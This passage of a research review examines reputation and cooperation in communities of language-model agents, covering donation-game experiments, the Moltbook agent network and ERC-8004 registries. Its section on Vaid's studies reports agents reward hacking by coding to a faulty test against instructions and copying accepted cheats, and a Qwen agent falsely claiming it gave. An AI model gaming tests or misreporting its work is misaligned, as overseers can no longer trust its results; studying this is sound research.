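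Donors also need to know recipients' records often enough. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) cite the standard condition under which a rule of helping anyone with a good enough record keeps out members who never give. The condition is qb > c, where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record, b is the benefit to the recipient, and c is what the donor gives up. Donors must therefore know the record more than a fifth of the time if the benefit is five times what they give up, and more than half the time if it is twice as much.

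A record of gifts alone can mislead agents. If A refused to help B, A may be selfish, or may have been punishing B for refusing somebody else. Under the rules that keep cooperation stable, refusing as punishment doesn't count against A, so a donor who meets A also needs to know how B treated others.

Even good information does not guarantee cooperation. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that members can sustain giving if recipients publicly report what donors did, but that universal refusal is also stable. If nobody acts on the reports, donors have no reason to earn a good reputation. Because both outcomes are stable, a community's first few exchanges could decide which one it reaches.

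### Generous and ungenerous starts

Vallinder and Hughes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which their makers have since replaced. Each population had twelve agents running the same model. Every agent started with 10 units. Donors could give away any share of what they had, and the recipient received twice that amount. Donors saw an accurate record of what the recipient had last given, what that recipient's partner had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

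After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined the next game. This continued for ten generations, and Vallinder and Hughes ran the process five times with each model. Agents would finish with an average of 30,720 units if every donor gave everything, and 10 if nobody gave.

Average wealth fell over the generations in all five GPT-4o runs. Several Gemini runs improved and then crashed. Three of the five Claude runs developed lasting cooperation. First-generation agents in those three runs gave away 50, 53 and 54 per cent of their units on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population may be bound to fail if early cooperation is below some threshold.

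The original paper gives only tentative support to Zhu and colleagues' firmer claim that the 2024 results depend on favourable starting conditions. If early generosity made no difference, the three successful Claude runs would still have the three highest starting figures for generosity one time in ten. Those figures are also averages over all twelve rounds of the first generation, so they partly reflect how the agents had already responded to one another. A generous start was not enough for success, since Gemini's agents in their best run began almost as generously as Claude's did in theirs.

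Zhu and colleagues also object that cooperation is not an equilibrium in a game of fixed length, because donors have no reason to give in the last round, and therefore none in the round before it, and so on. But Vallinder and Hughes did not tell their agents how long the game would last, so the agents could not reason backwards from the end.

All the agents in these runs had the same base model and instructions. The runs differed only because language models choose their words partly at random, yet some Claude populations thrived and others did not. This gives some reason to think that early conduct matters even in a community of copies, but the experiment concerns the average conduct of all twelve founders, not that of a reliable core among them.

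The surviving agents resemble a core in that newcomers learned from them, but wealth was all that qualified them for this role. In six generations of the best Claude run, the survivors had been more generous than the agents they outlasted, compared with only two generations of the best GPT-4o run. Newcomers in the GPT-4o population often learned from agents who had become rich by giving little.

### A population that is half altruists

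*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a reputation system for agents that can choose their partners. After each encounter, an agent writes a short opinion of its partner with a score from −1 to 1, and decides whether to keep a link to that partner for future dealings. It can also pass the opinion to a third agent, which judges how credible it is.

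Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet with twenty agents on GPT-4o mini, five times in each of three settings. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the second, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, an investor handed money to a trustee, whose funds then doubled, and the trustee could keep or break a promise to share the proceeds. The table gives the rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment over the last five rounds.

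| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Scores but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no scores | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Zhu and colleagues point out that RepuNet relies on altruistic agents, and the original instructions confirm it. Ten of the twenty agents had descriptions such as "an altruistic and cooperative individual", and the other ten were told to put their own gains first.

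These altruists were present in every condition, so they cannot explain why agents cooperated 93 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with RepuNet and 9 per cent without it. With RepuNet, the selfish agents must have cooperated about 86 per cent of the time even if all ten altruists always cooperated. Without it, the altruists cooperated at most 18 per cent of the time, even if no selfish agent ever did. Altruists made up half the population, but they were apparently unable to sustain cooperation without a way to tell who deserved it, and most of them stopped cooperating themselves.

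The experiment does not show whether RepuNet would work without the altruists, since every condition had ten of them. They may have provided the first good experiences from which others could form good opinions.

RepuNet also produced something like a core. All twenty agents started without links, and those with high scores gradually formed a dense cluster that cut off agents with low scores. The published network diagrams come from one run out of five in each setting. They illustrate how the cluster formed but don't test whether its earliest members were important to it. Higher scores were associated with cooperative behaviour in all three settings, which is unsurprising because the agents based the scores on that behaviour.

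Gossip added only about three percentage points, probably because an agent in a group of twenty soon has first-hand experience of many others. About 90 per cent of the gossip in the energy-saving setting was positive. In a large community, where members know most others only through gossip, this much praise would make positive gossip less informative.

### Gossip among self-interested agents

Zhu and colleagues instructed every agent to be rational and far-sighted, and to care only about its own total payoff. Nine agents played the donation game with a cost of 1, a benefit of 5 and γ = 0.99. After each donation or refusal, the recipient could post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

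The game had 36 rounds, enough for each possible pair to meet once. Zhu and colleagues told some populations that it would last exactly 36 rounds and others that it would continue indefinitely, but stopped both after 36. They ran each version five times on eight models. The table shows how often donors gave.

| Model | No gossip, indefinite | Gossip, indefinite | Gossip, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
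| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

The first two columns show that gossip can support cooperation in a population with no designated altruists. The effect is clearest for DeepSeek's reasoning model, whose agents never gave without gossip and always gave with it.

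Chance affected the results for Qwen and Gemini much more. Their averages of 69 and 60 per cent have standard errors of 24 and 22 percentage points, close to the largest that five runs can produce. Gossip made cooperation possible for these agents but did not ensure it, since some runs must have reached nearly full cooperation while others had almost none, even with the same model and instructions.

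Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that language models may have absorbed human assumptions about reputation and punishment from their training, so the agents may also have started with more in common than their instructions suggest. To see how much the results depended on ordinary language, they replaced the messages with a choice between 1 and 0. o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98 to 20 per cent when nobody had told the agents what the digits meant, but was 99 per cent when all of them knew that 1 meant approval. This suggests that a population can do without altruists more easily than without a shared understanding of its ratings.

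Further changes reduced cooperation in the weaker populations. Kimi and Qwen agents stopped cooperating altogether when they could no longer review their experiences between rounds. When donors could also post reports about themselves, cooperation fell from 94 to 15 per cent with Llama and from 69 per cent to zero with Qwen. One Qwen agent reasoned in its first round that nobody had a record yet, so it refused to give and falsely reported that it had given. Agents have the least reputation to lose by cheating at the start, as they do when pseudonyms are easy to replace.

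Gossip offered some protection against bad newcomers. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to give and never posted, the others gave it less as complaints accumulated. They also added two colluding agents that never gave, praised each other and made false accusations. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders. However, two dishonest agents are a much milder test than a dishonest core, because most of the reports came from ordinary agents.

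The last column of the table shows that the agents' expectations about the future affected their conduct. Every game lasted equally long, yet o4-mini's agents gave 98 per cent of the time if they expected the game to continue and 2 per cent of the time if they knew when it would end. Members of a real community might likewise behave well, and so earn high reputations, because they expect the community to last. A researcher would then see high reputations in communities that survive, even if the reputations had not helped them survive.

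### How far a reputation travels

In the donation game, every agent could read every message. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) studied what happens when information reaches only some agents. Their agents are simpler programs that learn by trial and error rather than language models, so the study is useful mainly for its account of how opinions spread.

Each agent holds an opinion of every other agent, from −1 to 1, based on what it has seen. It then averages its opinion with those of all agents within a chosen distance. Opinions stay private if that distance is zero, and all agents share them if it is unlimited, as on a site with public ratings. Since agents move or change groups, the neighbours who share opinions keep changing.

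Suppose three neighbours hold opinions of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.6 about A. After they share their opinions, each has an opinion of 0.2. Sharing helps if the three saw different parts of A's conduct, but it can also spread a mistake. Wu and Silva note that a whole population may agree on an inaccurate judgement.

All opinions start at zero, so the averaging counts agents with no information as neutral, which weakens early warnings. If one agent in a group of ten has seen A behave badly and holds an opinion of −0.5, while the other nine have seen nothing, the group's average is only −0.05.

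Wu and Silva tested the method in a prisoner's dilemma with changing groups and in Harvest, a game in which agents collect apples that stop growing back if they take too many. How widely reputational information spread affected cooperation in both games. In Harvest, spreading it also raised the agents' rewards and made harvesting more peaceful and sustainable. But Wu and Silva built reputation directly into what the agents learn to maximise and used fixed rules to determine which acts count as good, so the agents did not have to discover for themselves that a good reputation is useful.

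That discovery seems difficult for such learners. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Anastassacos and colleagues in which cooperation arose only with some fixed-strategy agents or an extra reward. In a test of Lin and colleagues' own method, one learner joined a population that already followed sound reputation rules. It reached 99 per cent of the payoff available under full cooperation, without an extra reward. Joining a community with working rules is apparently much easier than founding one, although the established agents in this test never changed their behaviour.

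### How cheating spreads

Newcomers can also learn bad habits from a community. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed. Vaid instructed agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

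Agents on gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most, cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of earlier submissions, labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty and agents had no examples to copy, 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence added to the rules, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the 68 single agents that read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not read it.

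Among agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. This difference probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the teams produced the cheats themselves. Some problems may have been easier to cheat on, and teams working on those would have had both more cheats in the record and more agents ready to cheat.

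In a later experiment Vaid avoided this difficulty by controlling what the record contained.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect of a single example is still large. It appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two smaller open models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

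Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. In another test, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Vaid proposes that agents copy both because an accepted cheat signals that the group permits cheating and because any visible cheat shows them how to do it. The reviewer test suggests that the second effect matters even without the first.

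Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents to track how cheating spread through a larger population. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

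The last comparison has the same weakness as the one in teams, because exposure depended partly on other agents' choices. Agents also cheated without a cheating neighbour. In a separate test, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none cheated when the record was empty.

### If the early core is unreliable

As the early core of an agent community answers questions and completes jobs, its work becomes the record that later members read. If newcomers learn from that record as Vaid's agents did, one unreliable member may be enough to change the behavior of many others.

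In one experiment close to this situation, agents saw the work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated, and 61 of 80 agents cheated too. The example of the five honest teammates alone made little difference. When one honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, the number who cheated fell to 12, and with two warnings it fell to 2. A few members who speak up may therefore protect a young community better than a larger number who quietly do good work.

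After the same warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82 per cent when the record already marked it as accepted. An honest core has the most influence before the community's checks approve a bad example, which favours early trust over trust that develops later.

A reputation system might not reveal that cheating has spread. In Vaid's task, honest code fails the faulty test and cheating code passes. Suppose 5 per cent of a community's jobs have such faulty tests, agents do all the other jobs correctly, and reputation is the share of jobs accepted. An honest community has an average reputation of 95 per cent. If cheating spreads until 94 per cent of agents cheat on the faulty jobs, the average rises to 99.7 per cent. A researcher comparing the two communities by average reputation would wrongly judge the cheating community more reliable.

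Replacing the unreliable members might not help if their accepted work stays where newcomers can read it. But the habit of cheating seems less durable than the record of that work. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those who started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. An agent community may therefore recover from a bad start more easily than a human one, if someone removes the bad examples from what its agents read. Vaid has not yet tested whether removing them stops the cheating from spreading.

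About four-fifths of Vaid's agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the experiments are strong evidence about that model in that situation. The results for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that which base models a community uses could matter more than who its first members are.

### Cooperation as a substitute for survival

Agents in these experiments could not join freely, leave for a rival community or return under a new name. The researchers assigned every identity, so the problem of free copies hardly arose. They were also the only operator, whereas in a real community the operators decide whether a poor reputation is worth repairing. On the live platform Moltbook, agents appear to respond only weakly to feedback, so incentives that work on an agent instructed to maximise its payoff may have little effect there.

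In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, each agent was the donor only four times, and Vaid's networks lasted five rounds on each problem. These runs were too short to show the pattern described by Cripps and colleagues' theorem, in which reputations hold up for a long time before they fade.

Ren and colleagues' investment game came closest to showing a community's collapse. Without RepuNet, agents at first formed loose clusters, but trustees broke their promises, partners cut their links and the network fell apart. This failure of useful exchange suggests one way unreliable members could end a community whose members are free to choose their partners.

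In the other games, a failed population kept playing. Without gossip, DeepSeek's agents refused one another in all 36 rounds and gained nothing, but they took part until the end because the program kept prompting them for another decision.

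## Observations of Moltbook, a social network of AI agents

Operators can withdraw their agents from Moltbook at any time, so agents can leave the community, unlike those in the laboratory games. The site opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on each other's posts, and vote posts and comments up or down. Upvotes on an agent's contributions raise its karma, the site's reputation score.

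*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents come to post on Moltbook. They run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on the operator's computer and works through a list of recurring tasks, called the heartbeat, every 30 minutes. To join, the operator installs a file of Moltbook instructions and confirms ownership by email and with a post on X. The agent then adds Moltbook to its heartbeat. On each visit it downloads a fresh checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, for instance by reading the feed, commenting or writing a post. Moltbook's owner can therefore change what the agents do by editing the checklist. Nobody pays the agent or its operator for taking part.

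### Activity since Meta bought the site

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report of 10 March cited by Zerhoudi and colleagues. Most studies of the site end before then. The main exception is *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), which followed the site from 27 January to 6 October.

The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90 per cent. By October, only a few tens of new agents were becoming active each day. The crawler that collected the data missed about 15 per cent of new posts from June onwards, far too few to explain the fall. The decline began weeks before Meta bought Moltbook, so the purchase cannot have started it.

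The number of posts fell much less. In October the site still received about 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day. Posts were down only about a fifth from the 12,176 a day that Zerhoudi and colleagues counted in the week before 25 February. This comparison is rough because the two groups treat spam differently and their crawls don't match. De Marzo and colleagues found more active agents in their busiest week than the 120,852 that Zerhoudi and colleagues found in 40 days.

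The platform has persisted, but most of its population has gone. It probably never had much useful exchange. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 per cent of authors never commented under their own posts, and that in 85.6 per cent of discussions no comment received a reply. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds. A program for recognising arguments found no connection between 64.6 per cent of comments and the posts they answered, but it was trained on human debates and may have missed some.

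### The search for a core

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for lasting leaders in the site's first days, up to 8 February. For each day, they built a network with links from each commenter to the agents it answered. They then calculated each agent's PageRank, which is high for agents that receive many comments, especially from other agents with high scores.

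The leaders, or supernodes, were the agents ranked above the largest gap between two neighbouring scores. If the top scores are 10, 9, 5 and 4, the largest gap is between 9 and 5, so there are two supernodes.

At first, the ten highest-ranked agents held a large share of all PageRank, but this share dropped sharply after a few days and stayed low. The number of supernodes never reached ten, and their identities changed from day to day. Li and colleagues conclude that Moltbook had no persistent core.

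The early concentration may largely reflect the small number of agents. The network had 19 agents on 28 January and 23,262 a week later. The top ten agents' share of the total score is lowest when all agents have equal scores, and this minimum fell from 53 per cent to 0.04 per cent over that week.

The rule for supernodes also exaggerates turnover. If the scores on the next day are 10, 7, 5 and 4, the largest gap is between 10 and 7, so the second agent is no longer a supernode even though no agent has overtaken it. Li and colleagues measured nothing equivalent to the two-block core from the Stack Exchange study, so their result concerns only a handful of top agents.

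They also tested whether agents recognised any leaders by publishing 45 posts that asked for influential accounts, notable posts or general recommendations. Only 15 received comments, and comments on five of these named an account or a post. Only one post drew valid recommendations, and those were inconsistent with each other.

Most posts on Moltbook receive no answer, which weakens this evidence that no agent was widely known. In the week after 5 February, only 32 per cent of posts received any comment, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. If the 45 posts date from around then, 15 answers is about what any 45 posts would have received. The evidence against a recognised core therefore comes mainly from those 15 answers.

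Other studies found that a small share of agents accounted for much of the engagement and many of the connections on Moltbook. Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, collected data on 11,874 agents over 30 days and found that the top 1 per cent accounted for 29 per cent of all engagement. Betweenness, which measures how often an agent lies on the shortest route between two others, was even more concentrated, with the top 1 per cent holding 46 to 65 per cent of it, depending on how the researchers built the network. Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, used the k-cores method on 39,924 accounts and found that a core of 0.9 per cent, or about 360 agents, had a large fraction of the connections.

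These results are compatible with the changing supernodes. One per cent of the agents in MoltGraph is about 119 accounts, whereas Li and colleagues looked at no more than ten at a time. A group of a hundred could dominate the site for weeks while the agents at the top changed every day. But the concentration figures cover a whole period at once, so they don't show whether the same agents stayed in the core.

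The MoltGraph sample is also small, at 57,465 posts, less than a twentieth of the number Zerhoudi and colleagues collected over a slightly longer period. A crawler that finds agents through popular feeds will probably find the most visible ones first, which could make the core look more dominant than it was.

In Sodano and colleagues' tests, the network stayed largely connected when they removed agents at random, but was highly vulnerable when they removed the best-connected ones, particularly those that commented on many others. On a human site, such losses might lead friends of the missing members to leave too, as in Garcia and colleagues' model. But a Moltbook agent returns at its next scheduled visit even if every agent it used to answer has gone, so the network could break into disconnected parts without any further departures.

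Moltbook also resembles human sites in ways not clearly connected with trust. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that highly connected agents interact mostly with less connected ones, as high-scoring users did on Stack Exchange. De Marzo and colleagues found that a few submolts attract most of the posts, and that a post receives new comments a tenth as fast after ten hours as after one. These patterns could arise because agents give more attention to whatever is already visible, even if none of them could tell reliable members from unreliable ones.

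### Who controls the leading agents

De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the cloud security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each. De Marzo and colleagues saw only 184,909 agents post or comment in more than eight months, so most registered agents were probably idle.

Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that Moltbook had no bot farms, because only eight of the 106,916 X accounts that owned agents owned more than one. But one person can open many X accounts. Of the owners' accounts, 71 per cent had neither a picture nor a description, and the median number of followers was zero. Many may belong to people who rarely use X, but accounts opened solely to register more agents would probably look the same.

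The ownership records in MoltGraph point to a much more extreme case, with 2,328 of the 11,874 agents, or 20 per cent, linked to the X account of Moltbook's founder. Mukherjee and colleagues explain that the founder created many agents to maintain and test the site. The records also list the founder as the owner of all ten agents whose posts attracted the most discussion.

If this is correct, one operator controlled the most prominent part of the core. But the records could be faulty, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found hardly any X account with more than one agent. Nobody has resolved this conflict, so it is unclear whether the ten agents should count as ten members or one.

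It is unclear how many Moltbook accounts are agents in the usual sense. The busiest account still active at the end of Zerhoudi and colleagues' crawl had made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median interval of 0.012 seconds between them. No language model could read a post and write a reply that quickly, so the account probably ran a simple script. A person can also dictate what an agent posts. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) points out that the instructions operators give their agents are private, and De Marzo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully verify how independently the agents act.

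### Karma and attention

Agents on Moltbook rarely use their votes to judge one another. Over the 40 days to 9 March, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3 per cent of comments and 53.9 per cent of posts received no upvotes. The 6.7 million comments received only 1,084 downvotes in total. The ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, so votes did little to discourage such content.

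An agent's karma was almost unrelated to its number of posts and comments. The correlation was 0.050, or 0.089 according to a figure in the same paper, so activity accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in karma with either value. The dynamic reputation score from the Stack Exchange study would rank the agents very differently. If the account with 58,995 actions had spread them evenly over the 40 days, its score would be about 89,000. An agent that posted once a day over the same period would score about 60.

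A few accounts held most of the karma. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everybody has the same amount, to almost 1, when one member has everything. Zerhoudi and colleagues give the coefficient for karma as 0.966 in the passage on karma but 0.935 elsewhere. Their coefficients for upvotes also differ, at 0.776 and 0.779 across posts and 0.901 and 0.931 across agents. The paper seems to mix two versions of the calculation. Both versions show extreme inequality, so the conclusion holds, but the exact figures are not reliable enough for comparing Moltbook with another site.

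Average karma is no more reliable. The median agent had a karma of 1, while the mean across more than 108,000 agents was 29. Five accounts held 551,000 karma between them, and excluding them would lower the mean to about 24.

The account with the most karma had 235,000 but had made only four posts. No post in the data had more than 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could have earned it at most 31,432. If the rest came from comments, it would be nearly a quarter of all the upvotes that comments received on the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues infer that such accounts received their karma from outside the normal voting system, though votes on deleted or missing posts might explain some of it.

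An author's karma was the strongest predictor of whether a post received any response, ahead of follower count and post length. Authors with more than 1,000 karma received comments on 95.8 per cent of their posts, compared with 40.4 per cent across the site. Using more recent data, De Marzo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.483 between an author's karma and the upvotes on a post.

Neither result shows that agents sought out authors they trusted. Upvotes on a post add to its author's karma, and both groups seem to have used karma totals from the time of the crawl. A post that became popular by chance would therefore raise its author's karma, which would appear to have predicted the post's popularity. To avoid this, a researcher would have to record karma first and look only at later posts.

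A reputation can also matter by changing how an agent behaves, but the evidence on this conflicts. Li and colleagues divided each agent's history into groups of ten posts and tested whether each group resembled the more popular or the less popular posts in the previous group. They found no tendency either way, and the results looked the same when they shuffled the votes at random. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and report that agents respond strongly to social rewards. Both findings could be right if approval leads agents to post more often without changing what they write, since Li and colleagues tested only the content.

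### How many agents stopped

Zerhoudi and colleagues counted an agent as stopped if its last post or comment came more than two days before the end of their crawl. By this definition, 49,891 of the 53,809 agents with at least five actions had stopped (92.7 per cent). The paper's later summary gives 96.5 per cent, apparently for agents of all activity levels.

They compare this with Reddit, where communities keep roughly 50 to 60 per cent of new users beyond the first week. But the Reddit figure depends on whether each newcomer stays active for more than a week after arriving, whereas the Moltbook figure depends on whether an agent was active just before one fixed date. An agent that joined on 28 January and posted every day until 5 March would count as stopped by the Moltbook measure. It would count as retained by the Reddit measure, as would an agent that left after eight days.

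Two days is also a short time for an agent to be silent, especially in this period, because around 1 March Moltbook began using its checklist to instruct agents not to post merely because some time had passed. An agent that followed this rule might visit every half hour, read the feed and write nothing for days. Even if it voted on posts, it would appear to have left, because votes did not count as activity.

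These problems affect the exact percentage more than the general pattern. The largest group of stopped agents had last been active around 1 and 2 February, more than a month before the crawl ended, so their absence was not just a two-day silence. De Marzo and colleagues' weekly figures confirm that most of the launch population did not stay. But both studies count accounts, so their data cannot show whether an operator lost interest or dropped one account and registered another.

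### When the instructions changed

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to identify six changes, then compared activity before and after each. A limit on comments, introduced on 31 January, had no visible effect. The table shows the other five.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Activity before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Agents visit every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with at least one comment: 90% before, 32% after |
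| 8 February | Limits on what new agents can do in their first 24 hours | Actions per new agent on the first day: 33 before, 4 after |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main submolt | Cryptocurrency posts there: 24,055 a day before, 4,167 after |
| 25 February | Puzzles before posts become public, and looser rules on following | Posts: 12,176 a day before, 31,629 after |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with the rule against posting only because time has passed | Posts: 33,868 a day before, 17,616 after |

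Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents follow firm limits and explicit checklist steps but ignore general advice. For example, the instructions had long recommended upvoting good contributions, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only after upvoting became part of the checklist, and then only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent.

The before-and-after figures probably exaggerate some of the effects. Cryptocurrency posts in the main submolt fell by 83 per cent after the ban, but all other posts there fell by about 79 per cent, calculated from the shares that Zerhoudi and colleagues report, so the ban explains little of the drop. Moltbook introduced the limits on new agents after a week in which comments flooded the site, so activity might have fallen anyway. The limits allowed three posts on the first day, but new agents averaged 3.57, so Moltbook apparently did not enforce that limit on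 everyone. The fall in March came straight after the surge in late February, and only four days of data follow the first archived copy of the new checklist.

All agents received each new file at about the same time, so there was no comparison group. Moltbook's owner could run a much better test by giving different checklists to randomly chosen agents.

Even without precise estimates, a simple calculation shows how a schedule can create activity. An agent that visits every half hour instead of every four hours makes 48 visits a day instead of 6. If it makes one contribution per visit, the highest dynamic reputation score it can reach rises from about 450 to 3,600. If a one-line edit to a file moved every agent to this schedule, average reputation would eventually be eight times as high, and a researcher might mistakenly conclude that the community had become much more committed.

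Survival on Moltbook may therefore depend more on operators and schedules than on trust among agents. Trust could still matter indirectly, if operators withdraw agents that get nothing useful from the site. Nobody seems to have asked operators why they left, so it is equally plausible that they lost interest after the launch.

### The missing comparison between submolts

Comparing Moltbook's submolts could show whether communities with a stable core survive more often than others, which Moltbook as a whole cannot show because it is only one case. De Marzo and colleagues found 33,324 submolts. The number that received posts in a given week peaked at about 3,400 and then fell by more than 90 per cent, to fewer than 340 in a typical week by the end. No study appears to have compared the submolts that lasted with those that stopped receiving posts.

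De Marzo and colleagues have published their crawl, so a first test could use public data. Most submolts would be too small to include. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the median submolt had two posts, and only 863 had at least ten. A researcher could identify the core of each of these 863 in its first 30 days, measure how many core members stayed, and check whether the submolt was still active in October. De Marzo and colleagues recorded the votes on many posts daily, so the researcher should also be able to estimate members' reputations at the time.

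Many submolts have no distinct topic. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5 per cent of 863 submolts covered nearly every topic in similar proportions. The travel submolt had no posts about travel, and the chess submolt had none about chess. Members of such a submolt may have no common interest that a core could serve.

Agents on Moltbook may not develop shared habits. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tracked word use in 20 submolts over eight weeks. New words spread widely, but the typical meaning of a word shifted about twice as much from week to week as on Reddit. Lin and colleagues suggest that conversations leave no lasting trace in the agents' base models, so each agent keeps returning to what it learned in training. If that is right, agents in a submolt might also fail to remember which members had been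 reliable, unless they keep their own records or look at karma.

The site's youth is another possible explanation for the shifting meanings. Lin and colleagues tried to rule it out by comparing Moltbook with a new Reddit community, where large shifts in one week tended to precede large shifts in the next. This tendency was statistically significant in the Reddit community but not on Moltbook. However, its estimated size in the Reddit community was 0.082, lower than the 0.17 to 0.19 they report for agent platforms, so the comparison does not settle whether youth explains the shifts.

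The instructions would also complicate any comparison between submolts. The largest, m/general, held 63.4 per cent of all posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data. It was the only submolt that appeared in the posting examples in all 41 archived instruction files, and it is one of five that every new agent joins automatically. Its survival and enormous growth probably owe more to those examples than to its early members.

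## Measurements of agent registries and their ratings

Karma counts only on Moltbook, and the site's owner controls the records. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for Ethereum that is meant to give agents an identity and a reputation that any platform can read. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together and whose entries nobody can delete. The first agents registered there on 29 January 2026. Registries that follow the standard also run on other blockchains, including BNB Smart Chain and Base, where transactions are cheaper.

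A registry is more like a directory with customer reviews than a community, and the agents in it may never interact. But its records are public, so researchers can see who rates whom and check whether the most active reviewers resemble a trusted core.

### How ERC-8004 works

Anyone can register an agent by sending a transaction from a wallet, an account that its holder controls with a secret key. The registry gives the agent a number and records its owner's wallet. The owner can add a link to a registration file, which describes the agent and lists its services. The registry accepts agents even if they have no file and do not work.

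An owner can transfer an agent's number to another wallet, and the agent's past ratings go with it. This allows the trade in names that Tadelis modelled. On the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, one contributor doubted that a score would mean much to a buyer. A trading agent might have a perfect score after making a 200 per cent profit, then lose money for its next owner because the market had changed.

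In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026), 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents changed wallets within about two weeks of launch. Many of these transfers may not have been sales. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them, each to a different wallet, apparently to distribute identities to users. The ratings in Liu's dataset are undated, so they cannot be used to tell whether agents changed hands after building up a good record.

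The rules for reviewers became looser as the standard developed. In the first draft, both the agent and the customer had to register, and the agent had to authorise the customer before the customer could rate it. A later draft, on Ethereum's standards site, let unregistered customers rate agents but still required permission. Contributors to the discussion thread objected that permission "does not solve the Sybil/spam problem" and only discourages feedback. The working version dropped the permission requirement, so any wallet can now rate an agent unless it belongs to the agent's owner or to someone the owner has authorised to manage the agent.

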